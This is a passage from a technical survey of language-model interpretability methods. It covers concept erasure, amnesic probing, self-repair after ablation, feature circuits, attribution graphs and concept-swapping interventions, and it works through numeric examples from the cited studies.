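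These scores come from classifiers trained on the erased codes, so they don't show whether BERT uses gender. That would require returning an edited activation to the model, and the code z is not such an activation. Obliviator has a similar difficulty, since *MANCE* (2026) points out that its output may not have the original number of dimensions. (*MANCE* itself constrains other erasure methods so that their edits stay close to natural activations.)

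Simai and colleagues' decoder can, however, produce an activation with a different value of the concept. They used it to steer a 7-billion-parameter model away from toxic text, which lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074. Two simpler edits reached 0.076 and 0.078 while keeping the text about as close to the prompt. The difference may be small because they edited the final layer, after which little nonlinear computation remains.

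### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to test whether BERT needs the grammatical properties that probes find in it. The study removed a property from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

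The researchers chose six properties to remove: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, dependency labels (a word's grammatical role, such as subject), named-entity labels, and the starts and ends of phrases. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
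|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much a property mattered for word prediction. Probes identified phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, but removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Dependency labels had the lowest probe accuracy, yet removing them hurt word prediction the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction was close to zero (p = 0.87). However, a test on only six properties could have detected only a very strong correlation,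 and the sizes of the drops aren't comparable because INLP removed very different numbers of directions for different properties.

The result for coarse parts of speech is the most convincing, because removing random directions instead did little harm. For dependency labels, removing random directions did almost as much damage as the erasure, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and both removed a large share of them. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, the scores after erasure and after random removal were both 4.7%, because INLP had removed everything.

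In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as extra input and retrained the final word-prediction step. This raised accuracy to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP must have removed other information along with the dependency labels. Even a full recovery would not prove that INLP had removed only the label, because retraining with the label can also compensate for unrelated damage, as they acknowledge.

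The errors also fit the erased property. When the word was hidden and INLP had removed coarse part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT sometimes replaced function words with content words, predicting "rotate" instead of "and" or "final" instead of "a", which general damage would not obviously cause.

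Belrose and colleagues later repeated the experiment with LEACE, removing part of speech from one layer at a time. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. With LEACE, the damage was mild up to layer 8 of 12 and greatest at layer 11, while INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Their control therefore seems to have corrected for much of INLP's excess damage.

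The smaller edits let Belrose and colleagues erase part of speech at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Scrubbing raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech.

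LEACE may also exaggerate how much a model relies on a concept. In the largest Pythia model tested, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. Losing that information alone should not make the model worse than one that uses only token frequencies, which has a loss of 2.66.

### Damage to correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that amnesic probing can make a model appear to use a concept that it doesn't use. A probe's direction often includes features that merely correlate with the concept, so projecting it out damages those features too. They prove that a probe can include such features even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly.

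Suppose a model has activations (m, p), where m is what the task needs and p is the concept. Inputs with the concept have activations (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and inputs without it have (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of p always identifies the concept, but a maximum-margin probe is trained to find the boundary furthest from the nearest point. A boundary based on p alone is 1 away from the nearest point, while one based on the direction (1, 1)/√2 is √2 away, so the probe learns the second direction, which mixes m and p. Removing that direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so a classifier that reads only m can no longer tell those inputs apart, even though it never used p.

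Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. An ideal erasure would not have affected this classifier. After enough rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%.

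Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be erased was sentence length. When the two agreed in 80% of the data, INLP had already mixed the features by the time accuracy first dropped. At that point, changing the length altered the predicted probability by about 25%, so the erasure had made the classifier depend on a concept it used to ignore.

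This is a serious objection to inferring from a fall in accuracy that the model uses the concept. The random-direction control does not address it, because random directions will rarely line up with the correlated feature. LEACE avoids the unnecessary rounds of projection but is still affected by the correlation, as the change to h1 in the two-unit network shows. If there are data in which the concept and the task vary independently, fitting the erasure on them helps.

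### Measuring completeness and selectivity

An erasure experiment needs an edit that is both complete and selective. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure both. *Completeness* (C) is how thoroughly an edit changes the targeted property, and *selectivity* (S) is how little it changes other properties. Their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), is the edit's *reliability*. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0.

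In a 2024 version of the paper, Canby and colleagues describe tests on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The intervention targets the grammatical number of "boy" and should leave that of "keys" unchanged. They read both numbers with *validation probes*, trained on separate data in which the two vary independently. This guards against the mixed directions Kumar and colleagues warn about.

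After a complete removal, the validation probe should assign 50% each to singular and plural. If it still assigns 70% to plural, it is 0.2 away from 50%, and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. (The factor of 2 makes the completeness 0 when the probe is certain of either answer.) If the probability that the other noun is plural moves from 90% to 80%, the selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.89, since 0.9 is the furthest it could have moved. The reliability is then about 0.72.

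Every method Canby and colleagues tested traded selectivity for completeness. In the published results, nonlinear edits were almost always more reliable than linear ones, and the more complete and reliable methods changed BERT's behavior more. The comparison was more mixed in the 2024 version, where linear edits did better in later layers. In that version, edits that install the opposite value, such as plural for singular, were also more complete and reliable than removals at every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious criticisms of this kind of experiment apply mainly to removal.

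The comparison does not fully separate the effect of using a nonlinear method from the effect of installing a new value. In the 2024 version, both removal methods were linear and all three nonlinear methods installed a new value, so only one method, a linear one that installs a value, helps tell the two effects apart. LEACE was not included. The nonlinear methods also work by changing an activation until a probe outputs the desired value, and such an edit might change the output of similar validation probes without changing the information BERT itself uses. The larger effects on behavior make this less likely, but they could partly reflect other damage, because the selectivity score covers only one other property.

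### Self-repair in language models

Even complete erasure at one layer may fail if later layers restore the concept. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT. When they left the word unmasked and removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have recovered the information from neighboring words or from nonlinear traces that the removal missed.

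McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers compensate for changes to an earlier layer's output in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two effects of each layer on the score of the model's most likely next token. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how the score changes when they resample the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may depend on the original output.

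This compensation is called the *Hydra effect*. In some examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. The model was trained without *dropout*, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off units during training and so rewards having backups.

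Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

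Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which reduces the divisor and increases the contributions of the other components. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head increases the other contributions by 2%. They rise from 9.5 to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough indication. They recommend holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes it most.

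Other repair comes from a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. If a head adds x to the score and a neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, together they add 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The neurons involved differ between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the model's current state holds a draft prediction, and that many layers correct whatever error remains in it. A later head could then do work that an earlier head left undone. But they also report that some basic types of head do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against this as a general account. Much of the apparent repair may be a side effect of pushing the model into a state it never normally reaches.

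Both studies examined how components affect next-token scores, and McGrath and colleagues do not settle whether features show the same compensation. Compensation was usually partial, so a single ablation will often reveal an important component but underestimate its effect.

### What a null result supports

When INLP was used to remove phrase boundaries from BERT, linear probes for them fell to chance, but word prediction did not get worse. Elazar and colleagues had edited the last layer, and they treat what follows it as one matrix multiplication. No later layer could restore the information, and a linear readout can make little use of information that remains in nonlinear form. The null result is therefore good evidence that this last step does not need phrase boundaries for the sentences tested.

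BERT may still use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and merely retain them afterwards. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase ends from layer 6 made prediction worse than removing random directions did. The same happened for phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, although the effects were small.

A null result in an earlier layer needs more support. Newly trained probes, including nonlinear ones, should fail to recover the concept from the edited layer and the layers after it. If they recover it from a later layer, the model could still be using it there, so the researcher has to repeat the erasure in that layer or hold the later components fixed. The researcher must include inputs where the concept should change the answer, and check effects prompt by prompt, because gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. It also helps to show that the same edit changes a behavior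 known to depend on the concept. Without this check, a null result could mean either that the edit failed to remove the concept or that the model does not use it.

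## Circuits built from features, and how interventions test them

Most of the experiments so far changed one representation and looked only at the model's output. Researchers can learn more by also predicting what should happen in between. Suppose features A and B are both active on a prompt, A comes first, and changing A changes the output. Two possible explanations are:

chain: B = A, output = B

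bypass: B = A, output = A

Suppose changing feature A changes both feature B and the output. A may affect the output through B (a chain), or it may bypass B, which is then a decodable copy of A with no effect on the output. Changing A alone can't distinguish these explanations, because B and the output change in both cases. Changing B directly changes the output only in the chain, while changing A and holding B at its normal value changes the output only in the bypass.

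The GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John consists mainly of attention heads. Researchers can also build circuits from features and the connections between them. Each node then has a concept label, which researchers can use to predict the effect of editing the node.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built such circuits in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They applied SAEs to the residual stream and to the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. They also kept the SAEs' error terms as nodes, so that the nodes together still add up to the original activations.

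To find the important nodes, they used pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The *indirect effect* of a feature a is how much m changes on "The teacher" when a takes the value it has on "The teachers". Measuring this exactly requires a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it from the gradient:

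indirect effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here a_clean is the feature's value on "The teacher" and a_patch is its value on "The teachers". The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes as a moves away from a_clean. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the features.

The estimate fails if the effect starts only above a threshold. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), a_clean = 0 and a_patch = 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. Here the points are 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.7 and the new estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. In their models, the original estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers.

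They kept the nodes whose average estimated effect was above a threshold, pruned the connections in a similar way, and tested the resulting circuit C with real ablations:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the full model's average preference for the correct verb, m(C) is the average preference when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its mean, and m(∅) is the average preference when all nodes are fixed at their means. As with other circuit scores, the result depends on the choice of ablation. To measure *completeness*, they computed the same score for the model without the circuit, which ideally gives 0. The network that computes min(h1 + h2, 1) shows why both scores are necessary. When the concept is present and ablation sets a unit to zero, h1 alone has a faithfulness of 1, but so does h2 alone, so a circuit containing only h1 is faithful but incomplete.

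The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". On new sentence pairs, feature circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the preference for the correct verb. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it. This comparison is biased toward features, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry anything the SAE missed. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The completeness result is more convincing, because ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the preference even with all the error terms left in place. Eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

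Marks and colleagues examined smaller circuits by hand for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". Some features detect whether the subject is plural and activate features that promote the matching verb. Others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. This account is plausible but incomplete. The circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they leave most of the preference for the matching verb unexplained.

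Gradient estimates may also miss important nodes. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead train a ranking of nodes to preserve the model's answers when they intervene on the lower-ranked ones. Their method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. But a circuit that always matched the full model would score only about 1, so on average the winning circuits favor the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. The researchers point out that the score has no upper limit, and they add a measure based on how often the reduced network still gives the right answer.

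### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits in a method they call SHIFT, which changes what a classifier relies on. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by using gender alone.

They computed a feature circuit for each classifier and interpreted the circuit's features from the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set these irrelevant features to zero and tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender"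 means how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, and 50% is chance.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Same, with the final step retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
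| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

An erasure method fitted to these training data could not have separated gender from profession, because the two always coincide. SHIFT could separate them because the researchers interpreted the features using other text. Their judgments correctly predicted how the classifier would treat male nurses and female professors, who were absent from its training data. The retraining in the fourth row used the original, biased data, in which gender still predicted the label, but the classifier did not return to using gender.

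This is strong evidence that the removed features together made the classifier depend on gender. It does not show that each of the 55 labels was right, and it supports only part of the circuit, because the researchers removed features without testing the connections between them. In Pythia, removing the 55 neurons most involved in predicting gender worked less well, even though the researchers had used the balanced data to choose those neurons. After the removal, accuracy was 75.5% on profession and 73.2% on gender.

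### Attribution graphs

SAE features describe activations, but the MLPs that compute one activation from another still consist of neurons that are hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended a method by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda that uses *transcoders*, sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for the MLP in layer ℓ is

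ŷ(ℓ) = sum of aᵢ dᵢ(ℓ) over all features i in layers 1 to ℓ

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ(ℓ) is the vector it writes to layer ℓ. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts in a set that excluded easy predictions.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement match the original exactly. They add the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction as a constant, called an *error node*. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens, and the numbers that rescale the residual stream. The only remaining nonlinearity is then each feature's activation threshold. The input to a feature t is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution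 of a feature s is its activation times a fixed weight:

contribution = aₛ × wₛₜ

These contributions are the edges of an *attribution graph*. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behavior. They then manually group features that have similar roles.

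The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the error nodes make the replacement model agree with the original on that prompt. Suppose the original computes x² and the replacement computes 3x. At x = 2 they give 4 and 6, so the error node is −2 and the corrected replacement, 3x − 2, also gives 4. But at x = 3 the original gives 9 and the corrected replacement gives 7. The difference can show up only when the input or an activation is changed.

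The replacement model may also skip steps that the original model performs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a long chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthened each other. The cross-layer version showed much shorter paths because a single feature can write to many layers. If the original model works through the longer chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but gets the mechanism wrong.

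Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

### Which predictions can fail

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by editing features in the original model. Because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, adding its vector at each of them could count its effect twice. They avoid this with *constrained patching*, in which they calculate the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model respond only after the last layer in the range.

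Some of the graph's predictions about interventions are true by construction. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and contributes 0.5 per unit to feature B, which also receives 1 from elsewhere. The input to B is 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3. Setting A to −4 changes this input to −4 × 0.5 + 1 = −1, and B switches off. If B reads from the layer where the edit ends, no other result is possible, because the calculation uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Only later effects are uncertain, such as whether the original model also reduces a third feature, C, that depends on B, and whether the model's answer changes. For this reason, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, regard the effect on the output as the most important validation.

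The addition problem 36 + 59 shows that a chain can predict more than the effect of a single feature. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, activity fell along the last-digit path, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. The graph correctly predicted that the error would be in the last digit, though the particular wrong digits shouldn't be given much meaning.

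A broader check gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Some of this agreement is probably automatic, because the edits covered a few layers and many of the affected features lie within or just after them. One layer after an edit, the replacement model's response was fairly similar to the original model's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. In most case studies, the researchers tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects are likely larger than typical.

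Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases, which include a question about the state containing Dallas and a rhyming couplet, therefore show what the model can do but give little evidence of how often it does so. Teams from several organizations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features.

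### Opposites in three languages

One of these cases is a good test of specificity. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They divided the task into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and found separate groups of features for each.

Suppressing the features for opposites at the last token and adding features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, changed the operation, so the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the size-related features on the word "small" with heat-related features from an English prompt about "hot" changed the operand, so the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that detect the language of the text, in the first few layers at the last token, changed the language of the answer but not its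 meaning.

The same synonym features, taken from English text, led to different correct words in three languages, so the later layers must have combined them with the original operand and language. These results would be hard to explain as a general push toward certain words. They are also evidence that the model uses the operation as a concept separate from any particular answer.

The weak point is that the model switched to synonyms only when the added features reached about 4 times their natural activation, and the main experiment used 6 times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that edits generally need extra strength because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Such strong activations may also work partly through a route that normal ones do not use, although that route would still have to depend on the operand and the language. The graph is also incomplete here, because the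 features for opposites seem to influence "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which an attribution graph can't show.

### Does a circuit describe the task?

A circuit that works on one prompt may not describe the task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it damages its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was the set of units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

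| Units | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across examples but not specific to a task, because many consist largely of the same MLPs, and ablating those damages almost any task. Circuits of neurons are task-specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. When Li and Subramani repeated the test with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

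The choice of attribution method also affects which units are selected for a circuit. A second method showed the same contrast between components and neurons, but its component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 with the first method's for the same task, where 1 means identical. By comparison, the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

The low consistency of feature circuits may be partly a problem with the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The dictionary had apparently split one role among many features, so two examples could share a mechanism without sharing many features. Researchers can group related features by hand, but then the circuit's consistency depends on the groups they choose. Li and Subramani measured individual features, so their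 result doesn't show whether the concepts recur.

### Moving an activation to another prompt

The synonym features still worked when Lindsey and colleagues added them to other prompts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran a similar test on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He selected heads whose removal mainly hurt performance on one kind of task, such as arithmetic or comparing numbers. Simple probes on these heads identified the kind of task with 76–93% accuracy. He then tested whether restoring a head's normal activation repaired the damage, and whether inserting that activation into another prompt also transferred the requested operation.

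In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to add or subtract clock times. Removing five heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head would be a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract.

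Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. An activation from another prompt that asked for subtraction raised it more, by 1.338, so the first increase can't be evidence that the head carried the instruction to add. The activation seems to have carried broad information about the prompt, which made several kinds of answer more likely.

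Quirke ran the full set of controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed clean transfer of the operation. The method could detect transfer in other settings. It recovered known function vectors on prompts that did not specify a task, and it recovered an instruction from the residual stream in one of three small transformers trained for the purpose. Neither control shows that it would detect an instruction carried by an attention head in a large model when the prompt already specifies a different task. The heads may also hold only part of the instruction, with the rest in components Quirke did not move.

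## Swapping the intermediate concept in multi-step reasoning

A language model could complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling its capital. It could also have memorized that sentences about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin". "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model uses that concept, it does so only internally.

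If a model uses the concept of Texas to answer "Austin", deleting that concept should make the answer less likely, but so would many kinds of damage. Replacing Texas with California tests a more specific prediction, that the model should answer "Sacramento". A damaged model that picked at random among the other 49 state capitals would give that answer only about 2% of the time.

In an early example with Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues deleted features one at a time by setting them to zero. The model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and they measured how much each deletion reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features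 still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This is good evidence that a feature's effect depends on the question. But the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they did not test whether replacing the California feature with one for another state would make the model name that state's capital.

### From Texas to California

Lindsey and colleagues swapped the intermediate concept for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built an attribution graph and grouped its features by meaning. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". Another path leads from Dallas to the answer without passing through Texas.

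The researchers tested the graph by clamping one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They had fixed the groups and labels before measuring any effects.

| Group inhibited | Effect on other groups | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, Texas hardly changes | Not described |
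| Say a capital | Not described | Words that are not capitals |

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features and inhibiting the "capital" features affect different parts of the graph, which general damage to the model would not easily explain. As with other attribution graphs, though, some of the effects between features follow automatically from the method. The answers also make sense, since without "Dallas" the model still names a capital but lacks the information that favors Austin.

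The researchers took features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some replacements worked only when the new features were activated more strongly, and in these cases the features did not represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. Another possible reason is that the prompt still contains the words "Dallas" and "state", so other features may continue to raise the probability of American capitals.

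The shortcut also affects whether a swap changes the answer. Suppose the path through Texas adds 2 to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3. Replacing Texas with California at the same strength gives "Sacramento" a score of 2 and leaves "Austin" with 3, so the answer stays the same even though the model uses Texas. At double strength, "Sacramento" scores 4 and becomes the answer. The model may therefore still use the intermediate concept when a swap fails, and a successful swap at high strength doesn't show that this concept normally determines the answer.

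### The same question for fifty states

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with one city for each of the 50 states. They grouped features automatically by their responses to a few short test prompts. For each pair of states, they suppressed features from one state's prompt and amplified the corresponding features from the other's.

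The answer changed to the intended capital for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs. This happened for only 0.7% with random features matched for number and layer, and for 4.2% with features selected only for their influence in the graph. The method also worked for book authors (77.8%), but less well for company founders (41.7%) and painters' first names (18.9%).

The researchers counted a pair as a success if swapping the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of them worked. When the first swap strength failed, they searched for a better one. A swap that includes the capital's features may simply insert the answer, so these rates don't measure how often changing the state alone is enough.

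The loss of the original answer is weak evidence. In three of the four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, but they rarely produced the intended answer. Measuring only suppression would have made the random features seem more important than the labeled ones.

Some swaps may fail because the model doesn't know the second fact well enough. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as replacements, and Birardi and Paulo point out that the model often doesn't rank these states' capitals first even without an intervention.

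*ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic method for labeling groups of features in attribution graphs, reports how steering each group affected another open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the Dallas question. Steering a group labeled as the first token of a capital city made "Texas", the intermediate concept, the most likely answer, at 93.4%. This fits the two-step account, because a model that had identified the state but could not name its capital might well give the state instead. Steering a group labeled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. This group combines the city and the state, so the result can't distinguish the two-step account from the shortcut.

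### The Jacobian lens

In the experiments above, the researchers had to find features and then label them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which takes its labels from the model's vocabulary. It gives each token a direction at each layer, based on how activations at that layer affect the model's output at the same position or later.

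Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to it also changes the final-layer activations at t and at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that describes these changes to first order. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

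To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before computing the final scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Each token's J-lens vector is its row of W J(ℓ). If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

The average matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what the model is doing with a concept in that prompt. Averaging over many contexts leaves the directions that generally make the model more likely to output a word, now or later. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise.

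To replace a source concept s with a target concept t, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors into a matrix V = [v_s, v_t] and find how much of each the activation contains:

c = V⁺h

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and c contains the two coordinates c_s and c_t. The researchers exchange them and leave everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. Written out, the new activation is

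h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

For example, suppose v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The pseudoinverse gives coordinates of 3 for spider and 1 for ant, because 3(1, 0, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0). After the swap they are 1 and 3, so h′ = (2.8, 2.4, 5). Dot products would have given 3.6 for spider and 2.8 for ant, because they don't correct for the overlap between the two vectors.

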